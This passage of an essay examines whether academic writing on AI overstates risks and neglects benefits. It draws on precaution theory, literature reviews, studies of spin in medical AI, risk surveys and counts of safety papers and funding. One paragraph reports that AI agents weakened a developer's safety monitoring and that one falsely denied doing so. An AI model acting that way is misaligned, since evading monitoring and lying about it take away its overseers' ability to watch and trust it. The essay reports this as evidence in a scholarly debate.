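| Subject of the paper | Value at stake | Probability without the paper | Percentage points the paper adds | Expected gain |
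|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial benefit | 1,000 | 95% | 1 | 10 |
| Averting a harm | 400 | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| A public-interest use | 200 | 10% | 15 | 30 |

The commercial benefit has the largest stakes but produces the smallest gain. Although it is worth five times as much as the public-interest use, it will almost certainly arrive anyway, so even a paper that made it certain would raise its probability by only five percentage points, for a gain of 50. The public-interest use comes out ahead because so few people are working on it that one paper can make a difference.

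The value of a paper therefore depends on how neglected its topic is, and large stakes alone do not justify writing one. Stakes still matter when a paper can change the odds. If the harm were worth 4,000 instead of 400, the same five percentage points would produce a gain of 200. Someone worried about extinction would fill in that row roughly this way. A low probability does not justify a paper either, since a use may be unlikely because it does not work, and another paper would then add nothing.

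The figures also apply only to the next paper. Suppose a hundred people write about the harm, and the paper after theirs adds one point instead of five. Its gain is then 4, which is less than the gain from the paper on the commercial benefit. A field that was right to begin with risk could therefore need to change its proportions later.

The same calculation can include crowding out. If the paper on the harm also frightens funders away from the public-interest use and cuts the chance of that use from 10% to 5%, the paper's value falls from 20 to 10. If the paper instead shows how to make the tool safe, and so raises that chance to 15%, its value rises to 30.

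Large stakes matter more when a warning has side effects. A warning that lowered the chance of the commercial benefit by only two points, from 95% to 93%, would reduce the expected benefit by 20 and cancel everything the paper achieved. A slight deterrent effect on something very valuable would therefore be enough to justify concern about underuse, even if risk papers stop few products. People who hold that concern still need evidence that the effect exists, and an effect of two points would be very hard to detect.

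### Harms that cannot be undone

In the table, an averted loss of 400 equals a gain of 400. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this kind of reasoning was wrong for the largest dangers. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, and many scholars see it as the theoretical basis of the precautionary principle. According to Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he thought people judging a potentially catastrophic technology should give worst cases more weight than hoped-for benefits. Jonas called this the "heuristics of fear". He meant that people often discover what they value by imagining its loss, so fear, as distinct from panic, can help them see what is at stake.

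The argument for concentrating on risk is that a society can usually accept later a benefit it first turned down, but it cannot undo the destruction of what it needs to survive.

Jonas also defended people whose warnings do not come true. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, and he thought it deeply unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. This makes it harder to judge risk-focused writing by whether its predictions came true, because a successful warning would count as an error. But people can use the same defence after every false alarm. Anyone who uses it should be able to name the people who acted on the warning, say what they changed, and explain why the harm was likely otherwise.

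A writer can also give bad prospects extra weight while describing them accurately. Jonas suggested that halting an ecological crisis might take tyranny and a "noble lie", but his rule does not require lying. A writer who exaggerates a danger and then asks readers to give dangers extra weight has counted the danger twice.

The rule covers only a small part of the literature on AI. Extinction or a permanent loss of human control would qualify. A biased hiring program would not, because although it seriously harms the people it rejects, the employer can withdraw it and compensate them. Even among the safety papers in Silva's collection, very few were directly about catastrophic dangers. Jonas gives a good reason to study a few subjects closely, but not to emphasize risk in general.

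A critic can reply that forgoing AI's benefits also causes irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient whom an AI-designed drug would have cured. Jonas's defenders can answer that humanity survives this loss and can still develop the drug later, whereas extinction would end everyone's prospects, including the patient's. That answer is strong when the danger really is extinction, but weak for lesser dangers.

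### When caution does the harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made losses of this kind central to his attack on the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he accepts weak versions, which mean only that governments need not wait for certainty before acting. He rejects the strong version, under which governments should regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objects that this version gives no guidance, because every option, including regulation, carries risks.

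One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit might save between 5 and 112 lives a year, and it would cost over $200 million a year. Some economists think that expensive regulation also causes deaths by making people poorer, and one estimate is one death for every $7.25 million spent. At that rate, spending $200 million would cause about 28 deaths. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that water companies would close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic in them. Sunstein does not endorse the estimate of deaths, but his argument only needs it to be possible, because the strong principle requires regulators to act on harms that are merely possible.

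His other examples are closer to the dispute about AI. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps them from getting good ones, a loss of what he calls "opportunity benefits". A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Restricting genetically modified food could deprive poor countries of crops such as golden rice. *Laws of Fear* (2005) makes the same argument at book length, covering subjects including terrorism and the pesticide DDT.

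Sunstein's argument applies less directly to academic papers than to regulations, because publishing articles on a drug's dangers does not in itself delay the drug. He thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at some of the effects and ignore the rest. He also thinks experts and the public disagree partly because experts weigh harms against benefits, while ordinary people attend mainly to harms. If AI experts also wrote mainly about harms, the public would lose a corrective to its own neglect of benefits.

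One practical defence of the precautionary principle is that it corrects other biases, since officials tend to neglect distant risks and most people are too optimistic about their own safety. Sunstein agrees that this is plausible in some settings, but adds that the people who would benefit from a technology may be just as easy to overlook. He also mentions a volume of case studies in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos. Governments have been both too cautious and not cautious enough, and Sunstein's logic does not show which mistake is more likely with AI.

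Sunstein and Jonas disagree less about catastrophe than their reputations suggest. Sunstein says a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, even though it amounts to one expected death. In *Laws of Fear*, he keeps what he calls an anti-catastrophe principle. A hostile reviewer in America Magazine complains that this would limit precaution to potentially catastrophic pollution. The review essay *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle* sees merit in his attack on the precautionary principle but finds several faults in his own proposals. Applied to AI, his position would allow special caution about extinction but require anyone who writes about lesser harms to consider what people would lose by avoiding them.

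In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) brought such losses into AI ethics under the name "underuse". Their committee of experts argued that a society can underuse AI as well as overuse or misuse it, and that underuse can result from clumsy regulation, too little investment, or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. If so, an ethicist who considers only the harms of using AI leaves out part of the ethics. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar on the committee, later returned to underuse in a discussion of Floridi's work, where Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* calls it an "often-overlooked" challenge.

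"Underuse" is a difficult term because it assumes that there is a right amount of use. A hospital that rejects a faulty diagnostic tool is not underusing AI. Floridi and colleagues allow for this by applying the term only to uses that people give up for the wrong reasons, but finding out whether the reasons are wrong takes research on risk.

They do not recommend fewer warnings. They think people will accept AI only if its benefits seem meaningful and its risks seem preventable, or at least manageable. An organisation that takes an ethical approach can therefore avoid serious mistakes and also take opportunities it would otherwise pass up for fear of making them. By this reasoning, a paper that only describes a fault could reduce the use of AI, but one that also explains how to fix it could increase use.

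Amodei names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. But he thinks that movements against technology have mostly been "more bark than bite" where individuals decide for themselves, and that the technologies truly held back tend to depend on collective political decisions. If he is right, academic warnings are less likely to put people off chatbots than to delay a use that needs approval from a government, a health service or a school board. Many public-interest uses need such approval, so they may be more exposed to alarm than commercial ones.

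### Choosing a direction

The division of labour works only if industry, left alone, will produce most of the benefits. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts this in Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda* (2024). He warns that the industry's present course could bring all of the job losses, misinformation and manipulation but "none of the transformative potential of AI", though he thinks there is still time to change it. He generally favours tools that help workers do more over tools that replace them. If he is right, the 95% in the table is far too high. Much of the benefit would then depend on which products companies build, and therefore on whether anyone had described better ones.

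The "none" in his warning was already hard to defend by January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. But that figure does not show who gains, which was his question, because an AI system that writes most of a company's code could make its programmers more valuable or put them out of work.

If the direction of technology is open, warnings alone give developers limited help, because a developer can avoid a harm by building something useful or by building nothing. Helm and Gerlek (2026), in the journal version of the *Empirical AI Ethics* preprint, distinguish a vertical approach, which applies general principles from outside, from a horizontal one, which works within projects to reduce their risks. They find both limited and propose that ethicists study how people in particular places live and what they value,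 combine that research with explicit commitments, and move from reducing risk to cultivating "technologies of hope". For example, an ethicist might begin by asking nurses on a ward what they would want a computer to do, before anyone had designed a system.

One good reason to be wary of this programme is that ethicists may be no better than companies at guessing which tools will prove useful. Another is that a company can easily turn a hopeful paper into advertising. The local research that Helm and Gerlek insist on offers some protection against both problems, because it gives the people who would use a technology a chance to say they do not want it.

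Critics can also change the direction of technology by stopping some of it from being built. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three visions of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects continued progress to lead to existential catastrophe. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants researchers to develop technology together with the communities it affects. Only DAIR's vision treats refusing to build as a stance that can be principled and necessary. But the engineers and money freed by a successful refusal will not necessarily go to anything better, so there is still a need to describe alternatives.

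Some critics of AI would say that they already have alternatives in mind. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Rumman Chowdhury, who then led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, rejected the contrast between pessimists in ethics and optimists in technology as a "false adversarial binary". She wrote that people in technology ethics are optimists too. But that concerns their motives, which readers cannot see, and a critic who has a better system in mind still has to describe it in writing if anyone is to build it.

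Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the risks of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he says that fear is not enough and that "we need hope as well", and that the value of a good future is one of his main reasons for working on the risks. He returned to those risks in a January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Axios, he feared that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. He treats the two concerns as complementary, but he heads an AI company and can write about whatever he likes, while a junior academic with one paper to write this year may have to choose between them.

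Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, see some merit in two extreme views of AI but find both reductive. One holds that only better technology can fix society's faults, and the other is a scepticism that stresses AI's unacceptable risks. They recommend instead paying attention to context and to what people decide to do with a technology. This advice is sensible for judging a single system, but it does not settle how a field should divide its effort. A funder choosing between another study of biased hiring software and a first trial of a sign-language translator would still have to estimate how much each would add to the work already under way.

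## What the papers say: reviews that code the content of the literature

In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart reviewed the academic literature on the ethics of systems that generate text and images, such as ChatGPT. He concluded that this literature has a "negativity bias" and repeats some alarming claims that have little evidence.

He ran 29 search terms through Google Scholar, the preprint server arXiv and the philosophy database PhilPapers, and gave five prompts to Elicit, an AI search engine for papers. He took only the top 25 or 50 hits from each search, which gave him 1,674 results, all from 2021 or later. Removing duplicates left 1,120 documents, of which 162 met his criteria. He then followed up reference lists and watched for new papers, accepting only reviews, overviews and taxonomies, and added 17 more. He went through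 all 179 papers paragraph by paragraph and labelled every statement about what is good, what is bad or what ought to be done.

This produced 378 distinct issues in 19 topics. Fairness was by far the most discussed, followed by safety, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Job losses came twelfth, and energy and water use fifteenth.

The ranking shows which topics the papers discuss most, but not how negative the papers are. Hagendorff's verdict on tone, which he gives in his discussion section, is a judgement. His labels covered both opportunities and harms, so he could have calculated the ratio between them, but he doesn't report one.

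His search terms were also weighted toward problems. Twelve paired "risk" with a product or technology, twelve paired "ethic" with the same products and technologies, and the other five were about alignment or safety. None contained "benefit" or "opportunity". In the published version (September 2024), Hagendorff concedes that this choice of keywords might have produced the negativity. In the February preprint, he had attributed it to human psychology and to the purpose of deontological ethics, which concerns duties and prohibitions.

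The keywords probably don't explain all of the imbalance. Authors who write about risk can also mention benefits, and few of these seem to have done so at any length. Hagendorff's summaries of the 19 topics describe benefits in only three: personalised learning in education, higher productivity at work, and faster creative work in art. So the papers he collected do look one-sided. But he excluded purely technical papers and any paper that did not discuss ethics for at least several paragraphs. A paper reporting a successful trial of a tutoring program would not have qualified unless it also discussed the ethics of such programs. His review is therefore decent evidence about papers on ethics and risk, but very weak evidence about academic writing on generative AI as a whole.

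### The claims he called inflated

Hagendorff complains that the literature is one-sided, and he also thinks that citation chains inflate some dangers. One paper suggests that a harm is possible, a second cites the first, and a third cites both. After twenty papers the harm looks well established, although nobody has added any evidence since the first.

His main example is the claim, which he found in many papers, that language models could help someone create a pathogen. Drawing on a writer known as 1a3orn, who had traced the citations back, he reported that the claim rested on only a handful of experiments, and that these could not show that models help more than a search engine does. This was a fair criticism of the evidence at the start of 2024. But those experiments could only test the models of the time, and a weak result for one model is little evidence about a much stronger one. In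 May 2025 Anthropic released a new model with extra safeguards against weapons misuse, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help. This precaution does not prove that the danger is real, but the early experiments are no longer grounds for dismissing the worry.

Hagendorff's second example is the claim that language models leak personal information. He replies that models are bad at connecting such information with a particular person, and that without this connection there is no violation of privacy. He cites one study from 2022, which tested models older than ChatGPT. His test for a violation is also narrow. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a privacy risk when a system correctly infers private facts about people without their consent, which a model can do without having memorised anything. It also warns that writers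 use "privacy" for very different problems, such as a model leaking its training data and a government watching its citizens. Hagendorff's own privacy topic included surveillance and the personal data that people type into chatbots. Even if the 2022 result still held, it would answer only the complaint about leaks.

Hagendorff accepts that training and running models emits a lot of carbon dioxide. He objects that AI systems emit less than people do when they complete the same tasks, again citing a single study. That may be true of each task, but the worry is mostly about total emissions. If a model does a task with a tenth of the emissions, and people then have twenty times as many of these tasks done, total emissions double.

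Newer evidence supports concern about AI's total environmental impact. Luna Carmeno and colleagues, whose review covers the environment as well as human well-being, report that running models often emits more than training them, in some cases ten times as much. They cite projections that AI will use 200 to 400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, a range that includes Britain's current consumption. They also report that AI's total electricity use has kept growing even as systems have become more efficient. Exact figures are hard to get because 84% of the use of leading language models involves models with no published environmental data. Concern about carbon has crowded out attention to other environmental effects, or at least has not increased it. Energy and carbon dioxide account for 72% of the environmental studies in the review, and water use for less than 5%.

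Hagendorff listed cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses as further worries with little evidence behind them. Luna Carmeno and colleagues say the effect on jobs is still highly uncertain. Evidence has grown most for the worry about cyberattacks, since AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws on their own. Hagendorff also called deceptive alignment (a model hiding its real aims from the people who test it) and evading shutdown "fictitious threats". OpenAI has since reported that some agents weakened its safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

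An author who presented a claim as established fact in 2023 was overstating the evidence, even if the claim became true in 2026. Hagendorff's criticism of how these papers argue therefore holds up better than his list of inflated dangers. His list also has some of the weakness he criticizes, because he dismisses two of his three main examples based on one study each.

### Papers by the people who build AI

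Highly cited technical papers have almost the opposite problem. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the annotation project from the thesis *Automating Ambiguity*. The project covered the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. They looked for social needs and possible harms, and recorded what the authors presented as valuable.

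Of the 100 papers, 98 never mentioned that the work could have negative effects. One mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. More papers mentioned a societal need, but 68 did not. Of those that did, 17 didn't explain how the research would meet the need, 11 gave some explanation and four gave a rigorous one.

These papers were therefore sixteen times as likely to mention a need the work might meet as a harm it might do. But at least 66 of them mentioned neither. Most of this literature doesn't discuss people, so it would be wrong to call it optimistic about AI's effects on them. The values that Birhane and colleagues found most often were technical, with performance in 96 papers and generalization (how well a model works on new data) in 89. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

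These papers contain almost no alarm, so critics of alarm cannot easily blame it for the papers' lack of a positive vision. The papers also offer very little to someone who wants academics to describe empowering uses of AI, although their authors could have described some.

Birhane and colleagues chose their sample for influence rather than to represent the whole field. The sample is also old, and all of its papers predate the NeurIPS requirement for broader-impact statements. Authors submitting to the conference now fill in a checklist on whether their paper covers both positive and negative effects on society, but they can answer briefly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a technical paper on language models, says only that its authors do not believe their work has any direct societal impact. That is a reasonable answer for research on how a model's layers interact, but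 a coder who recorded only whether authors had filled in the checklist would not learn how they thought AI would affect people.

Technical papers now discuss the limitations of AI systems far more often than they used to. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and used a language model to identify 14,648 that discuss the limitations of language models. By the first quarter of 2025, such papers made up more than 30% of all papers on language models. The most common subject was faulty reasoning, ahead of generalization, hallucination, bias and security.

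Counting these papers as expressions of alarm would be a mistake. To check their method, Kostikova and colleagues had people rate 445 abstracts. Of these, 277 mentioned a limitation, but 169 of those did so only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. Only nine were entirely about limitations. A coder who looked for negative words would probably count a paper on reducing a model's arithmetic mistakes as one about harm.

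### Where researchers overstate the benefits

In medicine, researchers have studied exaggeration of the opposite kind, which they call "spin". Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, examined 423 studies of medical AI published in 2023. They defined spin as distorting findings to make an AI tool look more beneficial than it is. In 56% of the studies, the conclusions in the abstract focused selectively on significant results. In 71%, the main text used strong phrases such as "clearly shows" to emphasise how well the model worked.

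Some of those strong phrases may have been justified, and in most cases only one reviewer judged them. Yuan and Tan also looked only for spin in AI's favour, so they could not have found a study that made a good tool look bad. Hagendorff's review has the same limitation in the other direction. Yuan and Tan's most worrying figure depends less on judgements about tone. They found that 24% of the studies recommended something for clinical practice without externally validating the model, which means testing it on data from outside the source used to build it. A model that works in one hospital can fail in the next, so a doctor who followed such a recommendation would be taking a risk.

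An earlier review, *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023), found similar habits in cancer research. It covered 62 papers from 2019 that used machine learning to predict how patients would fare or who would develop cancer. The reviewers judged that 35 of the papers used overly strong or leading words. In 15, the results did not match the analyses described in the methods section, mostly because they included comparisons not mentioned there. One team set out to build four models and reported only the "most robust" one. None of the 62 papers referred to a protocol, a plan written in advance that would let readers check for such changes.

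Publication bias is a worse selection problem for research on AI in education, because it affects which studies get published at all. Suppose a tutoring program has no effect and 100 teams test it. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, two or three will find an improvement by luck. If journals publish those and reject most of the others, anyone who averages the published studies will find a benefit that does not exist.

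Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, looked for publication bias in 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). Dozens of these meta-analyses had reported that AI produces large gains in learning. Bartoš and colleagues found strong evidence of severe bias, and results that varied so much from study to study that an average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool.

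One of the most encouraging papers, a meta-analysis of 51 studies published in a Springer Nature journal in May 2025, reported that ChatGPT had a "large positive" effect on students' performance. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that the publisher retracted it in April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". A separate reanalysis is titled *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*.

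AI may still help students. *ChatGPT in Education* (2025) argues that many of the experiments were too loosely designed to tell, because researchers often did not define how students were to use ChatGPT or what the comparison group did instead. The gains could therefore have come from something else, and the pooled figures could understate the benefit as well as overstate it. But the episode shows that an academic field can exaggerate in AI's favour and mislead decision-makers. A school that bought chatbots for every pupil because of the retracted paper, for example, would have relied on an exaggerated claim.

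It also weakens the idea that academics are generally prone to alarm. Königs compared AI ethics to psychology before the replication crisis, but education research is the closer match.

### Catalogues that list only harms

Some of the bleakest-looking numbers in the literature come from projects that were not designed to weigh benefits against harms. Slattery and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, built the AI Risk Repository to sort out the confusing vocabulary of AI risk. They found 74 existing lists and classifications of risks and copied out every risk named in them. They then sorted the resulting 1,725 entries by cause and by type of harm, dividing the harms into seven domains and 24 narrower categories.

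The catalogue leaves out benefits by design. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 entries for not fitting the definition of a risk. One of these, labelled "Governance - Regulation", came from a list with no explanation of how regulation was itself a risk. They open the paper by saying that humanity must understand and address the risks of AI to reap its benefits.

The total of 1,725 entries doesn't measure how risky AI is, though people may quote it as if it did. It counts the same risks many times because different lists name them. A risk that appears in most of the lists is one that authors often think of, but not necessarily because it is serious. Only 3% of the lists mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting. Slattery and colleagues sensibly treat these low figures as possible gaps in the lists, since the figures don't measure how large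 the risks are.

Hagendorff's review is one of the 74 sources. The AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the ethics of generative AI* (2024), a summary on the project's website, mentions his complaint about a disproportionate focus on risks, but the database adds the issues from his review to its list of risks. Anyone who cited both works as independent evidence that AI has many dangers would be counting some of the same papers twice, as happens in the citation chains he describes.

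Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, then put the 24 categories to 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. "Dangerous capabilities" came highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%.

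These figures are alarming, but the scale had no level for improvement. An expert who thought AI would make the public better informed could do no more than put all 100 points on "negligible" when asked about false information. The survey therefore could not have produced a positive verdict on AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that they asked about perceived danger and did no cost-benefit analysis.

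"Catastrophic" also has a broad definition: more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to something like democracy. The 12.8% that experts gave to false information could therefore mostly reflect financial losses or harm to elections. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, and got probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The difference in thresholds explains some of that gap, and the choice of participants may explain more of it. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

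The study is more useful for comparing risks with one another, which was its purpose. When the experts imagined that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, so the panel was still very worried, but it expected ordinary precautions to do a lot of good.

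### Tone by subject

The review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues comes closest to measuring the literature's lean directly. They classified each study's tone as positive or negative according to the balance of effects its authors reported, or as neutral if there was no clear balance. For each subject, the table shows whether positive or negative studies were more common, and the share of studies with that tone.

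| Subject of the study | More common tone | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Positive | 82% |
| Income | Positive | 55% |
| Health | Positive | 51% |
| Cognitive abilities | Positive | 49% |
| Subjective well-being | Positive | 46% |
| Employment | Negative | 48% |
| Social cohesion | Negative | 51% |
| Inequality | Negative | 57% |
| Existential risk | Negative | 65% |

Studies of AI's effects on a person or company tend to be positive, while studies of its effects on society tend to be negative. The environmental research follows the same pattern. Of the studies of a single application, such as a smarter electricity grid, 92% were positive, compared with 53% of those on wider consequences, such as people consuming more because AI has made things cheaper. Part of the apparent disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic fields may therefore be a difference in scope. A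 program can save energy in a factory even if AI as a whole increases consumption.

The positive tone on health has less data behind it than it might seem, because two thirds of those studies were conceptual, meaning they were arguments or reviews that involved no data collection. The share was 86% for studies on existential risk. The hopes and fears in these papers are therefore largely expectations. Most of the studies date from before 2025 because the database searches stopped at the end of 2024.

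On this evidence, papers on ethics, inequality and existential risk lean negative, and research on applications leans positive, sometimes more than the results justify. The most cited technical papers, at least up to 2019, mostly did not address the question. Someone who reads only philosophy journals and someone who reads only medical ones could therefore come to opposite conclusions about the academic literature, each accurate about the part they have read.

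Coding studies are much less useful for studying displacement, because they can't include papers that were never written. At best, they can track both kinds of writing over time. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) does this for twenty years of a conference on the web and social media by searching titles and abstracts for words associated with each kind. Between the earliest and latest periods, the share of papers with words about harm or unreliable information rose from 6.2% to 38.1%, and the share with words about support or well-being rose from 1.3% to 16.8%. The harm share gained more percentage points, but the well-being share grew by a larger factor, about thirteen compared with six.

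Some of the rise comes from longer abstracts, which have room for more of the words. Within the first 100 words of each abstract, the share mentioning harm still rose from 5.7% to 31%. The conference covers much besides AI, and a paper about harassment on a support forum could count under both headings. Still, the share mentioning what helps people also grew, when it should have fallen if writing about harm simply pushed out writing about what helps.

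## Where research effort goes: publication counts, funding and surveys of scientists

If alarm crowds out beneficial uses of AI, there should be less work on those uses than there would have been without it. That work could still have grown, but too slowly. The clearest signs of a problem would be falling output, a lack of funding or scientists avoiding the work, all of which can be checked in existing records.

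The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from 63,547 in 2024. In 2010, AI featured in less than 1% of publications in every field counted. By 2025, its share was 5.8% in the physical sciences, 6.5% in the life sciences and 8.8% in Earth science.

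Research on AI safety has also grown quickly, from a much smaller base. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output quadrupled over that period, but the share remained about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too. More than 16,000 AI papers appeared in the natural sciences in 2025 alone, over twice the number of safety articles ETO found in an average year. The two counts use different databases, so this comparison is only rough.

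ETO's 2% figure is now out of date, at least for the leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to analyze the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019.

| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
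| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The conference share was close to ETO's figure in 2023, the last year in ETO's estimate, and has since risen more than fivefold. The number of papers on other topics also rose by 77% between 2023 and 2025, so safety research did not grow by displacing other work. Ethics papers remained at 5% to 7% of Silva's collection from ten conferences. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) uses the wider category of "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency. It reports 1,278 such papers at leading conferences in 2024, up 29% in a year.

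### What the classifiers pick up

None of these figures measures risk-focused writing, and the mismatch is largest for ETO. Its staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to flag articles about safety. They kept the rules whose flags were correct at least 74% of the time, used them to label a much larger set, and trained a classifier on those rough labels, so ETO describes its totals as estimates.

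In interpreting the 2% figure, ETO's definition of safety research matters more than the error rate. ETO counts research on making AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects", which includes explaining a model's outputs, testing it in real conditions and removing unwanted bias. A paper on making a diagnostic tool more reliable in hospitals would therefore count. ETO leaves out moral arguments about fairness, most policy research, and papers on indirect effects, such as an article warning that widespread AI might destabilise some kinds of government. Much of the writing that critics call alarmist falls into these excluded categories. The 2% therefore includes a good deal of work that supports beneficial uses and omits many of the gloomiest papers.

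ETO also excludes research that uses AI to solve safety or fairness problems in other fields, such as detecting intruders in a computer network. That makes sense for a count of safety research. But not everything outside the count is work on benefits, because a great many of those papers merely raise a benchmark score.

The conference count defines safety more narrowly and puts ethics, fairness and factual reliability in separate classes, though its authors admit the boundaries are fuzzy. Its safety class, like Silva's, is mostly engineering. Of the 2,328 papers in that class, 657 are about interpretability and only three are about biological risk. The count covers only accepted conference papers, so it leaves out the preprints, reports and blog posts where much safety work appears.

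Counts of papers that mention AI overstate how many use it. Stanford HAI makes such a count, and notes that the total doesn't measure the quality of AI-enabled discovery. A geologist who uses an off-the-shelf program to sort photographs of rocks adds one paper to the total, and so does a chemist who warns colleagues not to trust AI. A stricter method is to have a trained language model look for papers that actually use AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* and reported an F1 score of 0.875. The F1 score combines the share of flagged papers that actually use AI with the share of AI-using papers that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

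Even a perfect count of AI in the natural sciences would reveal little about schools, courts or welfare offices, and it would not identify the uses most likely to be neglected. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. People who speak such dialects get less from AI than English speakers do, but the lack of a large market explains this at least as well as academic alarm does. The finding appears in the report's chapter on responsible AI, under fairness and bias, so a researcher coding the report would classify it as a harm, even though developers could use it to choose something useful to build next.

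### How much labour could risk research have taken?

The counts are more useful for setting an upper limit on how much risk research could directly displace work on benefits by taking up researchers' time. If every safety paper at the conferences in 2026 had displaced one paper on something else, there would have been 999 more of those other papers without safety research, an increase of about 9%. With ETO's older figure for AI research as a whole, the increase would have been about 2%.

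These upper limits are generous because they assume that everyone who wrote a safety paper would otherwise have written a different AI paper. Some would have worked in another field or left research. Many of the rest would have made models faster or more accurate, which doesn't necessarily empower anyone. Including the ethics literature would raise the limits, but the direct loss of labour would probably still not be large across AI research as a whole.

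A small area could still lose a large share of its researchers. If only 50 people work on translation for sign languages and ten of them move to AI safety, that area has lost a fifth of its researchers, and no total would show it. The limit also doesn't apply to deterrence. One widely read warning takes its author a few months of work, but it could put off hundreds of readers or a single large funder. The stronger versions of the crowding-out claim therefore depend mostly on deterrence, and publication counts don't measure how strong it is.

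### Money

Grants are harder to compare than papers, because funders don't sort their spending into risks and benefits. A cancer institute that pays for software to read scans will record the money as cancer research. A foundation that pays for an audit of the same software will probably record it as work on AI. Any total of grants labelled "AI" will therefore understate spending on beneficial uses.

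Public money for science is moving towards AI, at least in the United States. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a National Science Foundation memo of September 2026 named AI as a research priority and said it would transform the questions that researchers can answer. Schneier and Sanders complain that public investment in American science seems to be concentrating on AI at the expense of other disciplines. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, prepared the evidence for a strategy on AI in science. Its report warns about biased algorithms, fabricated data and the erosion of critical thinking, but presents these as problems to manage while giving more scientists access to AI tools. Neither the memo nor the report shows signs that alarm about AI has deterred funders.

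Philanthropy matters more for risk research. For the conference count, a search of the acknowledgements of safety papers found Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, in 120 of them. The next two philanthropic funders had ten and eight. But most of the recent growth has come from elsewhere. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of those to organisations, but too few to explain the trend. Safety philanthropy may have helped make the subject respectable, but it doesn't directly pay for most of the papers.

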